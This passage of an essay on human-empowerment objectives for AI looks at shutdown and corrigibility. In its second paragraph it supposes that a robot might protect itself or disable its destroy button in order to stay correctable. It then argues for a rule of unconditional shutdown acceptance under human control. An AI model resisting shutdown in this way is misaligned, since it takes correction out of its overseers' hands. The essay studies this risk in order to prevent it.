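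If the son is the principal, the robot should obey his order to shut down even if his mother loses far more than he gains. Potham and Harms call for qualified principals, outside oversight, and technical limits on some harmful orders. These measures would protect her, but the technical limits would be exceptions to the single goal.

The robot might also protect itself in order to remain correctable, since nobody can correct it once it is destroyed. If it added up the principal's control over all future steps, it could have the same reason to disable the destroy button as the useless robot in Heitzig and Potham's analysis. Potham and Harms avoid this by making unconditional deference, including acceptance of shutdown, part of how they define the goal. Their paper is a research agenda without experimental results, so it doesn't show whether training can produce such a goal.

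### The case against an outside rule

Most of these methods add something that does not follow from human empowerment, such as compensation, neutrality about lifespans, or a duty to obey. One could object that this gives up the approach's main attraction. Heitzig and Potham want safety properties to emerge from one objective "rather than being imposed separately". If designers have to add a rule whenever they dislike the objective's results, they might as well write a list of rules from the start.

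A designer can reply that human power still justifies the rule, even if the robot does not derive it. The designer can do the calculation from the off-switch example before anyone builds the robot. If the designer thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot will do harm without noticing, and that the woman will be wrong less than a third of the time when she decides whether to switch it off, then the woman has more power on average with a robot that always accepts shutdown. The robot doesn't have to share the designer's doubts, which matters most when it overestimates d, because the error that leads it to resist would also keep it from seeing that the rule is needed.

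Heitzig and Potham's approach leaves some room for such rules, since their objective already depends on choices about fairness and risk that do not follow from counting options. Accepting shutdown also does not bring back a term for the robot itself, because it gives no value to the robot's existence. Murphy and Woods's requirement that a robot hand over control smoothly would be compatible with this approach.

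Under this rule, the robot accepts every valid shutdown signal, even one sent by a hospital visitor while a patient depends on it. The hospital, rather than the robot, therefore has to decide who can send the signal, perhaps by giving staff a key or requiring two people to confirm a permanent shutdown. If these controls are poorly chosen, staff can change them without needing the robot to accept the change.
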